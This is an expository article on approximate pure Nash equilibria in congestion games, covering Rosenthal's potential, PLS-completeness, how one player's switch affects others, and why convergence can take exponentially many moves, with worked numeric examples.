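# Approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games: how sequences of best responses find them and how one player's move unsettles others

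## What is a congestion game, and when is an equilibrium approximate?

A congestion game is a model of players who share resources, where the cost of using each resource rises with the number of users. The economist Robert Rosenthal introduced the model in 1973. The standard example is drivers choosing roads, and *Computing Equilibria* (Roughgarden, 2009) also mentions firms competing for production processes and animals migrating between habitats. Rosenthal proved that if players keep switching one at a time to lower their own costs, they must eventually reach a pure Nash equilibrium, a state in which nobody can gain by switching alone. His proof does not establish how long this takes, and in the worst case the number of switches grows exponentially with the number of players. Researchers have therefore also studied approximate equilibria, in which some players could still gain by switching,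 but nobody can cut their cost by more than a fixed factor.

### Players, resources and costs

A congestion game has n players and a finite set E of resources. Each player has a set of available strategies, and each strategy is a set of resources. For a driver, the resources are stretches of road and the strategies are the routes from home to work. Every resource e has a latency function f_e(x), which gives the delay each user experiences when x players use it. Latencies are non-negative and never fall as x grows. They depend only on how many players use the resource, so one driver slows a road as much as another.

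A state S is one choice of strategy for every player. The load n_e(S) is the number of players who use resource e in state S. The cost of player u adds up the latencies along u's strategy:

c_u(S) = sum of f_e(n_e(S)) over all resources e in u's strategy.

An improving move is a change of strategy by one player that lowers that player's cost while everyone else's strategy stays the same. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the lowest cost, given what the others are doing. A state with no improving moves is an exact pure Nash equilibrium. "Pure" means that each player chooses one strategy instead of drawing one at random.

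*The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria* (Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar, 2004) illustrates this with three drivers, A, B and C, who travel from an origin O to a destination T and may pass through the junctions X and Y. The cost per driver on each road is as follows.

| Road | 1 user | 2 users | 3 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| O to X | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| X to T | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| X to Y | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| O to Y | 4 | 6 | 7 |
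| Y to T | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Suppose A drives O–X–Y–T, B drives O–X–T and C drives O–Y–T. The roads from O to X and from Y to T then carry two drivers each, and the others carry one. A's delay is 3 + 1 + 5 = 9, B's is 3 + 2 = 5, and C's is 4 + 5 = 9. This is not an equilibrium, because C can switch to O–X–T and have a delay of 5 + 3 = 8. A's delay is then 7, and A can reduce it to 5 by switching to O–Y–T, which no other driver is using. The delays of A, B and C are now 5, 6 and 6, and no one has an improving move. The game is symmetric, meaning that all players have the same set of strategies. In most road networks, drivers start and finish in different places, so their strategy sets differ.

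### Rosenthal's potential

Two switches were enough for three drivers. That the switching must stop in every congestion game follows from a single function of the state, Rosenthal's potential:

Φ(S) = sum over all e of [f_e(1) + f_e(2) + … + f_e(n_e(S))].

The formula can be read as if the players arrived one at a time. The first user of a road e experiences latency f_e(1) on arrival, the second experiences f_e(2), and so on. Φ is the sum of these latencies over all players and roads, and it does not depend on the order of arrival.

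The useful property of Φ is that when one player switches, it changes by exactly the change in that player's cost. Let player u switch from strategy s to strategy s′, taking the game from state S to state S′. Resources in both strategies keep their load, and so do resources in neither. On a resource that u leaves, the load drops by one and Φ loses its last term, f_e(n_e(S)), which is what u was paying there. On a resource that u joins, Φ gains the term f_e(n_e(S) + 1), which is what u will now pay there. Adding these up,

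Φ(S′) − Φ(S) = [sum of f_e(n_e(S) + 1) over resources joined] − [sum of f_e(n_e(S)) over resources left] = c_u(S′) − c_u(S).

In the three-driver network, Φ starts at 18. C's switch saves C 1 unit and lowers Φ to 17, and then A's switch saves A 2 units and lowers Φ to 15.

Every improving move therefore lowers Φ, so no state can repeat. Since there are finitely many states, every sequence of improving moves ends, and it can only end at an exact equilibrium. This holds whichever player moves at each step, and whether or not the move is a best response. In 1996 Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley proved the converse, that every game with an exact potential of this kind is equivalent to a congestion game.

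Fabrikant and colleagues warn against treating Φ as a measure of how well the players are doing as a group. The potential counts early arrivals on a road at the low latency they met on arrival, although everyone on the road experiences the latency of the full load. Φ therefore never exceeds the sum of the players' costs, but a move that lowers Φ can still raise that sum.

The argument also gives no useful general bound on the number of moves. The number of states is too large to serve as one. According to the lecture notes of the University of Bonn's *Algorithmic Game Theory* course, a game with n players and m resources needs only nm numbers to describe its latencies, yet may have as many as 2^(nm) states. With ten players and ten resources, that is a hundred numbers and about 10^30 states. Some games have a better bound, based on how far Φ can fall. If all latencies are whole numbers no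 larger than L, each improving move lowers Φ by at least 1, and Φ starts no higher than nmL, so there are at most nmL moves. This bound is useful when L is small, but it grows with the value of L, not with the number of digits needed to write it. A latency of only forty binary digits can be close to a trillion.

### Local search and the class PLS

Finding an equilibrium by improving moves is a form of local search. Local search starts from some solution and repeatedly moves to a better one that differs by one small change, stopping when no such solution exists. The final solution is a local optimum, which need not be the best overall. In a congestion game, the solutions are the states, a small change is a switch by one player, and a better state is one with a lower Φ.

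Scheder and Tantow (2025), in *Lexicographic PLS-complete problems*, use a graph problem to show where the difficulty arises. The points of a graph are divided into two groups, and single points move across as long as each move raises the number of edges between the groups. Each move gains at least one edge, so there can be no more moves than edges. If the edges have weights and the goal is to raise the total weight between the groups, a move may gain almost nothing compared with the total. Counting edges then no longer limits the number of moves in this way, and the problem becomes as hard as any local search problem of its kind.

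"Of its kind" refers to the class PLS (polynomial local search), which David Johnson, Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis introduced in 1988. Roughgarden describes a problem in PLS through three fast procedures. The first produces a starting solution, the second computes the value of any solution, and the third either returns a better solution or reports that the current one is locally optimal. Congestion games with explicitly listed strategies fit this description because any choice of strategies can be the starting solution, Φ gives its value, and trying every alternative strategy of every player either finds an improvement or shows that there is none. Each step is fast, but the number of steps may be enormous. A problem in PLS is PLS-complete if every other problem in PLS can be efficiently translated into it, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for them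 all. Fabrikant and colleagues proved that finding an exact pure equilibrium of a congestion game is PLS-complete.

PLS-completeness concerns every method of finding a local optimum, including methods that don't follow the path of improving moves. This matters because other methods can solve some local search problems faster. Roughgarden's example is linear programming. The simplex method solves it by local steps and can be slow, while interior-point methods don't use those steps and always run in time polynomial in the size of the input.

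PLS-completeness is also weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness. Every congestion game has an equilibrium, and checking one is quick. If finding one were NP-hard, an equilibrium of a suitably built game could serve as a short proof that, say, a given graph has no large group of mutually connected points. Complexity theorists do not believe that such short proofs exist in general. Roughgarden judged in 2009 that a fast method for all of PLS would be very surprising, but less of an upheaval than a fast method for all of NP.

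Finding an exact equilibrium is still difficult when players can randomise. Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* that finding one in mixed (randomised) strategies is complete for a smaller class, CLS, even when players choose paths in a network and every latency is proportional to the load. CLS consists of the problems in both PLS and PPAD, the class associated with finding Nash equilibria in general games.

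### Approximate equilibria

The alternative is to look for an approximate equilibrium. For a number ρ ≥ 1, a ρ-move is a switch by a player u that lowers their cost from c_u(S) in the current state S to less than c_u(S)/ρ. A ρ-approximate equilibrium is a state in which no player has a ρ-move. Setting ρ = 1 gives the exact equilibrium, and a larger ρ can admit more states.

In an example game with four players, each strategy is a single resource. Resource a always costs 5, resource b costs its load, and resource c always costs 3.5.

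| Player | May use | Starts on | Cost at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | a or b | a | 5 |
| P2 | b or c | b | 3 |
| P3 | b | b | 3 |
| P4 | b | b | 3 |

At the start, b has load 3, so each of its users has cost 3. The potential Φ is 11, with 5 from a, 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 from b and 0 from the unused c. The players' costs add up to 14. P2's cost would rise on c, and P3 and P4 have no alternative, but P1 could lower their cost from 5 to 4 by joining b as its fourth user. The state is therefore not an exact equilibrium but a 1.25-approximate one, since 5/4 = 1.25 is the largest factor by which any player can cut their cost.

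Papers define ε in two different ways when they write this factor. Chien and Sinclair, in *Convergence to Approximate Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games*, call a state an ε-Nash equilibrium if no player can switch and bring their cost below (1 − ε) times its current value. Their phrase "by more than a factor of ε" means saving more than a fraction ε of the cost. Dividing by 1 − ε turns their condition into the one above, with ρ = 1/(1 − ε). Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Spirakis (2008), in *On the performance of approximate equilibria in congestion games*, require a player's current cost to be at most (1 + ε) times the cost after any switch, so ρ = 1 + ε. P1's possible saving of one fifth corresponds to ε = 0.2 in the first definition and ε = 0.25 in the second. The two factors are nearly equal when ε is small, but ε = 0.5 gives a factor of 2 in the first and 1.5 in the second.

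Both conventions are multiplicative, meaning that they compare costs by their ratio. An additive approximation would allow every player to forgo a saving of up to some fixed amount. Five minutes is half of a ten-minute commute and less than one per cent of a ten-hour haul, so one additive limit can be very loose for some players and very strict for others. Christodoulou and colleagues prefer the multiplicative form for this reason, and because it does not depend on the units of cost. However, the ratio depends on costs that no choice of route can avoid. If every route includes a sixty-minute ferry crossing, a choice between ten minutes and five becomes a choice between seventy and sixty-five, and the ratio falls from 2 to about 1.08 although the saving is still five minutes. And a player who can reduce their cost to zero has a ρ-move for every ρ, however small the saving.

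A player may pass up a small saving because switching strategies itself has a cost, which Chien and Sinclair suggest imagining as a charge set as a percentage of the player's current cost. Approximate equilibria can also absorb small inaccuracies in the model, as Caragiannis, Fanelli and colleagues (2011) note in *Efficient computation of approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games*, referring to Christin, Grossklags and Chuang (2004), *Near rationality and competitive equilibria in networked systems*. If each true latency lies within 5% of the modelled one, a player's true cost at an exact equilibrium of the model is at most 1.05 times the modelled cost, and the true cost of any alternative is at least 0.95 times its modelled cost. Even an exact equilibrium of the model is therefore only guaranteed to be a 1.05/0.95, or roughly 1.11-approximate, equilibrium of the true game.

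Observed drivers do not minimise their costs exactly either. Zhu and Levinson (2015), in *Do People Use the Shortest Path?*, tracked residents of Minneapolis–St. Paul by GPS for eight to thirteen weeks and found that most did not take the shortest path. In *Searching for empirical evidence on traffic equilibrium* (2018), about 28% of observed routes coincided completely with the shortest path under the travel times drivers experienced, and about 38% did so when the comparison allowed a 10% difference between routes. These percentages are based on how much road two routes share, not how many minutes a driver lost, so they are evidence against exact best responses but do not show which ρ would describe real traffic.

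An approximate equilibrium also differs from an approximate minimum of Φ. Good general methods exist for getting close to a local minimum in any PLS problem, but Fabrikant and colleagues point out that applying one to Φ is not enough, because closeness in the potential does not carry over to the costs of individual players. Suppose Φ is 1,000 and one player has a cost of 2 but could switch to a strategy with a cost of 1. Switching would halve that player's cost but lower Φ by only 0.1%, which a method working on Φ might well treat as negligible.

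## What does one player's switch do to the others?

When a player switches, Rosenthal's potential Φ changes by exactly as much as that player's own cost. The switch also changes other players' costs, but Φ does not include those changes. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of driving on a congestible road, which can save one person time while imposing a cost on everyone else. Because of these effects, a player who had nothing to gain from switching may now have a reason to switch.

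### Joined, vacated and kept resources

Suppose player u switches and takes the game from state S to state S′. Resources that u keeps have the same load as before, so a bystander v, who stays put, notices the switch only on those of v's own resources that u has joined or left:

c_v(S′) − c_v(S) = [sum of f_e(n_e(S) + 1) − f_e(n_e(S)) over v's resources that u joins] − [sum of f_e(n_e(S)) − f_e(n_e(S) − 1) over v's resources that u leaves].

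When a player switches, its total latency gains the full latency of each resource it joins and loses the full latency of each resource it leaves. The total latency of another player already using one of these resources changes only by the amount the switch raises or lowers that resource's latency.

In the three-driver network of the previous section, C switched from O–Y–T to O–X–T, which B was already driving, and reduced C's own delay from 9 to 8. The switch raised the latency of O–X from 3 to 5 and that of X–T from 2 to 3, so B's delay rose from 5 to 8. A, who drives O–X–Y–T, was also delayed by 2 more on O–X, but the latency of Y–T dropped from 5 to 1 when C left it, so A's total delay fell from 9 to 7.

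Whether another player wants to move after a switch also depends on that player's alternatives. Caragiannis and colleagues distinguish two ways in which other players' moves can unsettle someone. The player's current delay may rise, or the delay on an alternative may fall. The second happened to A. Before C's switch, O–Y–T would have given A a delay of 6 + 5 = 11, which was more than A's delay of 9. C then left both roads on that route, and the delay A would have there fell to 4 + 1 = 5. A's own delay also fell, but only to 7, so A now had a reason to switch to O–Y–T. C's switch also made O–X–T worse for A, raising the delay A would have there from 6 to 11.

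### The four-player game played out

In the four-player game of the previous section, one player's switch raises the present cost of others. P1 starts on a, which has a fixed cost of 5, and the other three share b, where each player's cost equals the load. Only P2 can use c, which has a fixed cost of 3.5.

| State | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | Total cost | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 14 | 11 |
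| P1 has moved to b | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 10 |
| P2 has moved to c | 3 | 3.5 | 3 | 3 | 12.5 | 9.5 |

At the start P2 has no reason to leave b, where its cost is 3, because its cost on c would be 3.5. P1 then moves from a to b and lowers its own cost by 1. This increases the load on b to 4, which raises the costs of P2, P3 and P4 by 1 each. P3 and P4 can do nothing about this, but P2 can now lower its cost by 0.5 by moving to c. When it does, the load on b returns to 3 and the game reaches an exact equilibrium, because P1's cost would be 5 if it moved back to a, and P2's would be 4 if it moved back to b.

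P2's only switch lowered its cost at the time, but P2 ends up with a cost of 3.5, up from 3 at the start. P1 ends up with a cost of 3, which is even lower than the 4 that made its move worthwhile.

The length of this sequence depends on the tolerance ρ. With ρ = 1.2, P1 moves because 5/4 = 1.25 is above ρ, but P2 does not because 4/3.5, about 1.14, is below it. Play stops after one move, in the state with the highest total cost of the three in the table. With ρ = 1.1, P2 moves as well and the players reach the exact equilibrium. With ρ = 1.25 or more, nobody moves.

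### Falling potential, rising total cost

P1's move lowers Φ from 11 to 10 but raises the total cost from 14 to 16, because P1 saves 1 and three other players lose 1 each. In general, when a player joins a resource with k users, all k of them incur the increase in its latency, and the change in Φ does not include those increases. It also does not include the benefit to the players who remain on a resource when someone leaves. P2's move saves P2 only 0.5, but it also saves 1 for each of the three players still on b, so the total cost falls by 3.5 while Φ falls by 0.5.

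Fanelli, Moscardelli and Skopalik (2011) note in *On the Impact of Fair Best Response Dynamics* that if all latencies are linear, with the form ax + b and a and b non-negative, the total cost lies between the potential Φ and 2Φ. Improving moves never raise Φ, so no sequence of them can bring the total cost above twice its starting value.

Other games have no such constant limit. *The Price of Uncertainty*, by Balcan, Blum and Mansour, gives an example in which players seek benefits instead of avoiding costs. Players are numbered from 2 to n. Player i starts alone at a private site worth 1/i and may move to a common site worth 1, whose users divide its value equally. The players move in order. Player 2 goes from 1/2 to 1, player 3 from 1/3 to 1/2, and player i from 1/i to 1/(i − 1), so each move is a best response. The total benefit starts at about ln n and ends at 1. With n = 1,000, it falls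 from roughly 6.5 to 1. The potential, however, rises by 1 − 1/n, the sum of the gains players make when they move. The total benefit falls because each new arrival at the common site reduces the shares of the players already there.

### How large the disturbance can be

Without some restriction on the latencies, one player's switch can raise another's cost by an arbitrarily large factor. If a road costs 1 for a single user and a million for two, a second driver multiplies the first driver's cost by a million. Chien and Sinclair exclude such roads with the α-bounded jump condition, which requires f_e(x + 1) ≤ α·f_e(x) for every resource e and every x ≥ 1. One extra user then raises each latency by at most a factor of α, and so raises a bystander's cost, which is a sum of latencies, by at most the same factor. A departure cuts the cost of a bystander's alternative by at most a factor of α.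 If one switch both raises a bystander's present cost and lowers the cost of an alternative, the ratio of the first to the second can grow by a factor of up to α².

The condition permits steep latencies, including exponential ones such as α^x. In the three-driver network α is 5, because the second driver on Y–T raises its latency from 1 to 5. The condition rules out a resource whose latency is zero for the first user but positive once more users join, since any multiple of zero is zero.

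Polynomial latencies of degree d with non-negative coefficients satisfy the condition with α = 2^d, as Caragiannis and colleagues observe. Going from x users to x + 1 multiplies the term x^k by (1 + 1/x)^k. This factor is largest at x = 1, where it equals 2^k, which is at most 2^d because k ≤ d. The factor is much smaller on crowded resources. If the latency is x³, a second user multiplies it by 8, an eleventh by about 1.33, and a hundred-and-first by about 1.03.

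Rogers and Roth (2013), in *Asymptotically Truthful Equilibrium Selection in Large Congestion Games*, measure the disturbance by differences instead of ratios. They define a game's sensitivity Δ as the largest amount by which one extra user can raise any resource's latency, and a player's regret as the amount by which a best response would lower that player's cost. If no strategy uses more than L resources, another player's switch raises a player's regret by at most 2LΔ, because the player's current cost can rise by at most LΔ and the cost of the best alternative can fall by at most LΔ.

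A player who has just made a best response has no regret. If players move only when they can save at least τ, the others must make at least τ/(2LΔ) moves before that player moves again. With routes of at most 20 roads, a sensitivity of 0.0001 and a minimum saving of 0.1, that is 25 moves. Rogers and Roth scale all latencies to lie between 0 and 1, so with m resources Φ is at most mn and the players make at most mn/τ moves in total. Dividing this total by the minimum number of moves between one player's turns shows that each player moves at most 2LmnΔ/τ² times. If Δ shrinks like 1/n as the number of players grows, this limit does not depend on n.

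Balcan and colleagues relate one player's influence to errors in the players' knowledge of their costs. Suppose one player can change the others' costs by at most a factor of α, and always in the same direction. Then errors of up to a factor of √α, upwards or downwards, can have the same effect on everyone's best responses as that player's moves. In their example, a set-covering game, the users of a resource split its price, so each pays less when more players use it. A single player who moves arbitrarily can cause the others, through their best responses, to move from an equilibrium close to the lowest possible total cost to one about n times as expensive.

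The structure of the strategy sets determines how widely a disturbance spreads. *Resource Competition on Integral Polymatroids* (Harks, Klimm and Peis, 2014) studies games in which players distribute units of demand over resources and the strategy sets have the structure of a matroid or a generalisation of one. In a matroid, such as the spanning trees of a network, a player whose strategy is not optimal can always improve it by exchanging one resource for another. Suppose that, starting from an equilibrium, one player places an additional unit on resource r. Only users of r can then have a reason to move, and any user who does has a best response that shifts a single unit from r to another resource. This shift returns the load on r to its original level and puts the surplus unit on the other resource, where it may give a new group of users a reason to move.

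P1's arrival on b and P2's departure to c follow this pattern, but switches between routes in a road network generally do not. In the three-driver network, C's switch changed the load on four roads, and A's reply changed the load on three.

### What it takes to unsettle a settled player

Suppose player v has no p-move to a certain alternative strategy, for some p ≥ 1. Write x for v's present cost and y for what the alternative would cost, so that x ≤ p·y. Other players then move, once or many times, while v stays put. Let x′ and y′ be the new values, and suppose that v's cost has risen by at most δ and the cost of the alternative has fallen by at most δ. Then

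x′ ≤ x + δ ≤ p·y + δ ≤ p·(y′ + δ) + δ = p·y′ + (p + 1)δ.

This inequality is a step in Caragiannis and colleagues' analysis of their algorithm. A rise of δ in v's own cost adds δ to the right-hand side, but a fall of δ in the alternative's cost adds pδ, because v would accept a cost up to p times that of the alternative.

Dividing by y′ shows that v could now cut their cost by a factor of at most p + (p + 1)δ/y′. The same δ can therefore matter little to one player and a lot to another. For example, when p = 2 and δ = 1, a player with a current cost of 100 and an alternative at 50 may see these change to 101 and 49, a ratio of about 2.06. For a player with costs of 4 and 2, they may change to 5 and 1, and the player could then cut their cost by a factor of 5.

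The mover's own cost also limits the δ that the move can cause. A bystander's cost can rise by at most the mover's new cost, which includes the latency of every resource the mover joins. On a resource e that the mover leaves, the mover's latency was f_e(n_e(S)), and a newcomer's would have been at most α times as much. The cost of a bystander's alternative can therefore fall by at most α times the mover's old cost. Since the mover's new cost is lower than the old one, neither change exceeds α times the old cost.

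With linear latencies, for which α is at most 2, a player whose cost is 1 can, by switching, change another player's current cost, or the cost of that player's alternative, by at most 2. If the other player's current cost is 1,000 and the alternative's is 500, the ratio of the two rises from 2 to at most about 2.01. Players with high costs, however, can severely affect a player with a low cost. Suppose a player is alone on a road whose latency equals its load, and so has a cost of 1. If twenty players who each have a cost of 1,000 elsewhere add this road to their routes, the first player's cost rises to 21. The road also adds 21 to the cost of each of the twenty, which is about 2% of their total.

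The algorithm by Caragiannis and colleagues settles high-cost players first. Many low-cost players can together still disturb a high-cost one, so the algorithm also has to limit the combined costs of the players who move later.

A player may also have some slack before another player switches. In the four-player game, P2 started with a slack of 0.5, and P1's arrival used it up by adding 1 to P2's cost. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, study one kind of slack at exact equilibria. They compare the equilibrium with the highest total cost to an allocation with the lowest. For each player, they compute how much that player's cost would rise if only that player switched to their strategy in the lowest-cost allocation. The stability margin is the sum of these increases divided by the total cost at the equilibrium.

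Hill and colleagues prove that in games where the equilibrium is as inefficient as the class of games allows, the margin is zero, so every player is indifferent between staying and switching to their part of the best allocation. An arbitrarily small disturbance in the right direction then gives a player an improving move, but a ρ-move for a fixed ρ above 1 requires a disturbance that is large enough in proportion to the player's cost.

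### When a waiting player's cost falls

Other players' moves can also make a bystander better off, as C's did for A. Chien and Sinclair proved that in a sequence of sufficiently large improvements, Φ must fall too, by an amount tied to the bystander's saving. Let every move in the sequence cut the mover's cost by more than a fraction ε, which in terms of ρ-moves means ε = 1 − 1/ρ. If player v does not move between state S and a later state S′, then

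Φ(S) − Φ(S′) ≥ ε·[c_v(S) − c_v(S′)].

The proof uses the resources in v's strategy that have fewer users in S′ than in S, since only their costs can have fallen. For each such resource e, some player was the first to leave after S. Just before that player left, e still had at least n_e(S) users, so that player's cost on e was at least f_e(n_e(S)).

One player may have been the first to leave several of these resources in a single move. All of them were in that player's strategy, so the player's cost was at least the sum of their latencies. The move saved the player more than a fraction ε of that cost, and Φ fell by the amount saved. Every other move in the sequence also lowers Φ, so summing over all such moves shows that Φ has fallen by at least ε times the sum of f_e(n_e(S)) over these resources. v has saved at most that sum on them, and any of v's resources that gained users only reduce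 the saving, so the inequality follows.

The minimum improvement is essential. Suppose v shares a road with one other driver, and the road costs 100 for two users and 1 for one. If the other driver leaves for a route that costs 99.99, Φ falls by 0.01 while v's cost falls by 99. With ε = 0.1, the other driver leaves only for a route that costs less than 90. Φ then falls by more than 10, which exceeds ε times the fall in v's cost, 0.1 × 99 = 9.9.

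The proof does not assume bounded jumps, and it allows players to have different strategy sets and move in any order. Chien and Sinclair use the lemma for sequences in which the player with the highest cost may have to wait for a turn. If that player's cost is still high when the turn comes, their move lowers Φ substantially. If the cost has dropped in the meantime, the other players' moves have already lowered Φ by at least ε times the drop.

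## Why can reaching an exact equilibrium take exponentially many moves?

Every improving move lowers Rosenthal's potential Φ, but the fall can be tiny compared with Φ itself, so play can take many moves. Fabrikant and colleagues proved that some congestion games have states from which every sequence of improving moves needs exponentially many moves to reach an equilibrium. Unlike their PLS-completeness result, this one concerns only play, and it does not rest on any unproved assumption. They proved both results by translating a problem in logic into a congestion game.

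### From clauses to resources

The logic problem has variables, each true or false, and clauses, each with three variables and a positive weight. A clause fails if its three variables all have the same value. Local search flips one variable at a time, and each flip must lower the total weight of the failing clauses. Schäffer and Yannakakis proved in 1991 that finding an assignment that no single flip improves is PLS-complete.

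In the game, every variable becomes a player and every clause becomes two resources, one for "true" and one for "false". Each player has two strategies, which are to use the "true" resources of all the clauses that contain its variable or to use the "false" resources of those clauses. A resource has zero cost with one or two users, and a cost equal to the clause's weight with three.

A resource has three users exactly when its clause fails, so a player's cost is the total weight of the failing clauses that contain the player's variable. In Φ, the first two users of a resource contribute nothing and the third contributes the clause's weight, so Φ is the total weight of all failing clauses. Flipping a variable improves the assignment exactly when the corresponding player's switch lowers that player's cost, so the equilibria are exactly the assignments that no flip improves.

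A small formula with five variables, V1 to V5, shows how this works. It has three clauses:

- V1, V2, V3, with weight 3
- V1, V2, V4, with weight 2
- V2, V3, V5, with weight 4

| State | V1 | V2 | V3 | V4 | V5 | Weights of failing clauses | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | true | true | true | false | true | 3 and 4 | 7 |
| V1 has switched | false | true | true | false | true | 4 | 4 |
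| V2 has switched | false | false | true | false | true | 2 | 2 |
| V1 has switched back | true | false | true | false | true | none | 0 |

V1 switches to "false" to escape the cost of 3. V2 then switches to escape a cost of 4, but becomes the third user of a "false" resource that V1 and V4 already share. That resource now costs each user 2, so V1 returns to "true". V1 has moved twice and ended up with its original strategy. If V2 had moved first, its switch alone would have led to the same final state.

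### How the moves multiply

Φ starts at 7 in this game and falls by at least 1 with each move, so no sequence can have more than seven moves. A sequence can be exponentially long only if the weights are exponentially large.

In *On the Impact of Combinatorial Structure on Congestion Games*, Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking (2006) build long sequences of best responses that work like a binary counter. A change in a high digit resets the lower digits, much as V2's switch sent V1 back to "true". The lower digits then run through all their values again, so each extra digit doubles the length of the count.

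Fabrikant and colleagues' result requires starting states from which every sequence of improving moves is exponentially long. One long sequence is not enough, because a better choice of moves might avoid it, as V2's switch would have done in the example. Schäffer and Yannakakis had already constructed formulas with starting assignments from which every sequence of improving flips is exponentially long. Since each flip is one move in the game, the game has starting states with the same property. *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (2008) uses the term "tight" for translations that preserve slow local search in this way.

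Predicting where play will end is even harder. Fabrikant and colleagues proved that finding an equilibrium reachable by improving moves from a given state is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

### Symmetric games, small jumps and linear latencies

In the translated game, players have different sets of strategies. Fabrikant and colleagues make the game symmetric by adding a distinct marker resource to each player's strategies and then letting every player choose any strategy. A marker has zero cost with one user and an enormous cost with two or more. If two players used the same marker, some other marker would be free, and one of the two could avoid the enormous cost by switching to it. At an equilibrium, each marker therefore has exactly one user, and the players reproduce an equilibrium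 of the translated game, though perhaps with their roles exchanged.

Finding an exact equilibrium is still PLS-complete when latencies can't jump sharply. Chien and Sinclair give each of a clause's resources a latency of w, the clause's weight, for one or two users and 2w for three. This adds the same constant to the latency of both of a player's strategies, so the exact equilibria stay the same. Each marker has latency D for one user and 2D for more, where D is 1 plus twice the number of clauses times the largest weight. An extra user then at most doubles any latency, so the game satisfies the bounded jump condition with α = 2.

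The added constants do change the approximate equilibria, as Chien and Sinclair point out. In the five-variable example, D is 25, and V1's first switch lowers V1's cost by a factor of 1.1, from 33 to 30. In the original game, the same switch lowers the cost from 3 to 0, so it is a ρ-move for every ρ.

The problem is also hard when latencies are linear. Ackermann and colleagues start from the graph problem in the first section, in which points move between two groups to raise the total weight of the edges between the groups. They translate it into a threshold game, in which each player chooses between a single resource and a bundle of resources. In a version with linear latencies, each point is a player and each edge of weight w is a resource with latency w·x, where x is the number of players using it. A player can join, using the resources of all its edges, or stay out and have a fixed latency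 of 1.5W, where W is the total weight of its edges. The latency of joining is W plus the weight of the player's edges to others who have joined. A player therefore prefers to join when those edges make up less than half of W, which is exactly when joining raises the weight between the two groups.

Road networks are harder to handle, because drivers can combine parts of different routes into routes that match no strategy in the original problem. Fabrikant and colleagues ruled this out with a long and intricate construction, and Ackermann and colleagues found a much simpler one based on a grid. In a version by Anagnostides and colleagues, each of a player's two options has its own row and the column with the same number. To use an option, the player drives along its row to the diagonal and then down its column. The routes of any two players cross at one road, whose latency is proportional to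 its load. Horizontal roads have higher latency in higher-numbered rows, by enough to make every detour slower than the intended route.

Finding an exact equilibrium in a road network is PLS-complete even with linear latencies. *Improving approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* (2020) cites a proof that finding an approximate equilibrium is also PLS-complete when latencies are arbitrary.

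### Single resources and spanning trees

If every strategy is a single resource, improving moves always reach an equilibrium after polynomially many steps. A player who moves compares just two latencies, and only their order matters. We can therefore sort the latencies of all resources at all loads and replace each with its rank, giving equal latencies the same rank. Every improving move in the original game is still an improving move after this replacement.

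In the four-player game from the earlier sections, the latencies 1, 2, 3, 3.5, 4 and 5 have ranks 1 to 6. The potential computed from these ranks starts at 12, falls to 11 when P1 moves to b, and falls to 10 when P2 moves to c. If the latency of 5 on resource a were a million instead, P1's move would lower Φ by 999,996 but would still lower the rank potential by 1.

With n players and m resources there are at most nm ranks, and each player adds at most one rank to the new potential. The potential therefore starts at n²m or less and falls by at least 1 with each move, so play ends after at most n²m moves. Ackermann and colleagues credit this bound to Ieong and colleagues.

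Replacing latencies with their ranks can fail when a player adds up several latencies. Suppose four roads have latencies 1, 4, 5 and 10, which gives them ranks 1, 2, 3 and 4. Exchanging the road with latency 10 for the two with latencies 4 and 5 reduces the player's total latency by 1. But it raises the player's total rank from 4 to 2 + 3 = 5, so the new potential rises.

Ackermann and colleagues extended the argument to strategies that form the bases of a matroid. In the standard example, each player chooses a spanning tree, a set of links that connects all the points of a network without forming a loop, and each link's cost depends on how many players use it. Removing a link splits the tree into two parts, and any other spanning tree must contain a link that rejoins them. *A Unified Model of Congestion Games with Priorities* (Takazawa, 2024) defines matroids by this property. Given any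 two strategies, a resource that only one of them contains can always be exchanged for one from the other to form a valid strategy.

When a player replaces one tree by a best response, the exchange property makes it possible to pair each new link with a link that it replaces. No new link can cost more than its partner, since the player could otherwise do better by keeping the old one. At least one new link costs less, because the player's total cost falls. Each pair is again a comparison of two latencies, so the potential computed from ranks falls by at least 1. The number of resources in a strategy is called the rank of the matroid, and if no player's matroid has a rank above r, the players reach an equilibrium after at most

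n² × m × r

best responses. Ten players who build spanning trees on ten points, with all 45 possible links available, need at most 100 × 45 × 9 = 40,500. Each of them has 10⁸ trees to choose from, so the game has 10⁸⁰ states.

The bound holds for all latency functions, even ones that fall with the load, and players may have different matroids. It requires best responses because another improving move might combine one large drop in latency with several small increases, which can raise the sum of the ranks. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) uses fast convergence in games where all players have the same matroid to find equilibria that also withstand small random mistakes by the players.

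Ackermann and colleagues also proved that no condition wider than the matroid property can guarantee fast play if it restricts only the players' individual strategy sets. After we remove every strategy that can never be better than some other one, any set that is not a matroid allows an exchange like the one in the road example, where a player chooses between one resource and two or more others. The proof builds the counter from such exchanges, but this requires freedom to choose the latencies and how the players' resources overlap. A particular class of games may therefore still be easy because of its overall structure.

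Even a small departure from the matroid property can make an equilibrium hard to find. Suppose each link in a player's spanning tree stands for a fixed path through an underlying communication network, and players share the cables along these paths. Each player still only has to find a minimum spanning tree, but replacing one link can now change the load on many cables. Ackermann and colleagues proved that finding an equilibrium of this game is PLS-complete.

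### When all drivers make the same journey

In symmetric network games, where all drivers share an origin and a destination, an equilibrium can be found quickly without simulating the drivers' moves. Fabrikant and colleagues replace each road e with n parallel links, each with room for one driver, and give the links the costs f_e(1), f_e(2), …, f_e(n). They then compute a minimum-cost flow of n units from the origin to the destination, a problem for which fast methods exist.

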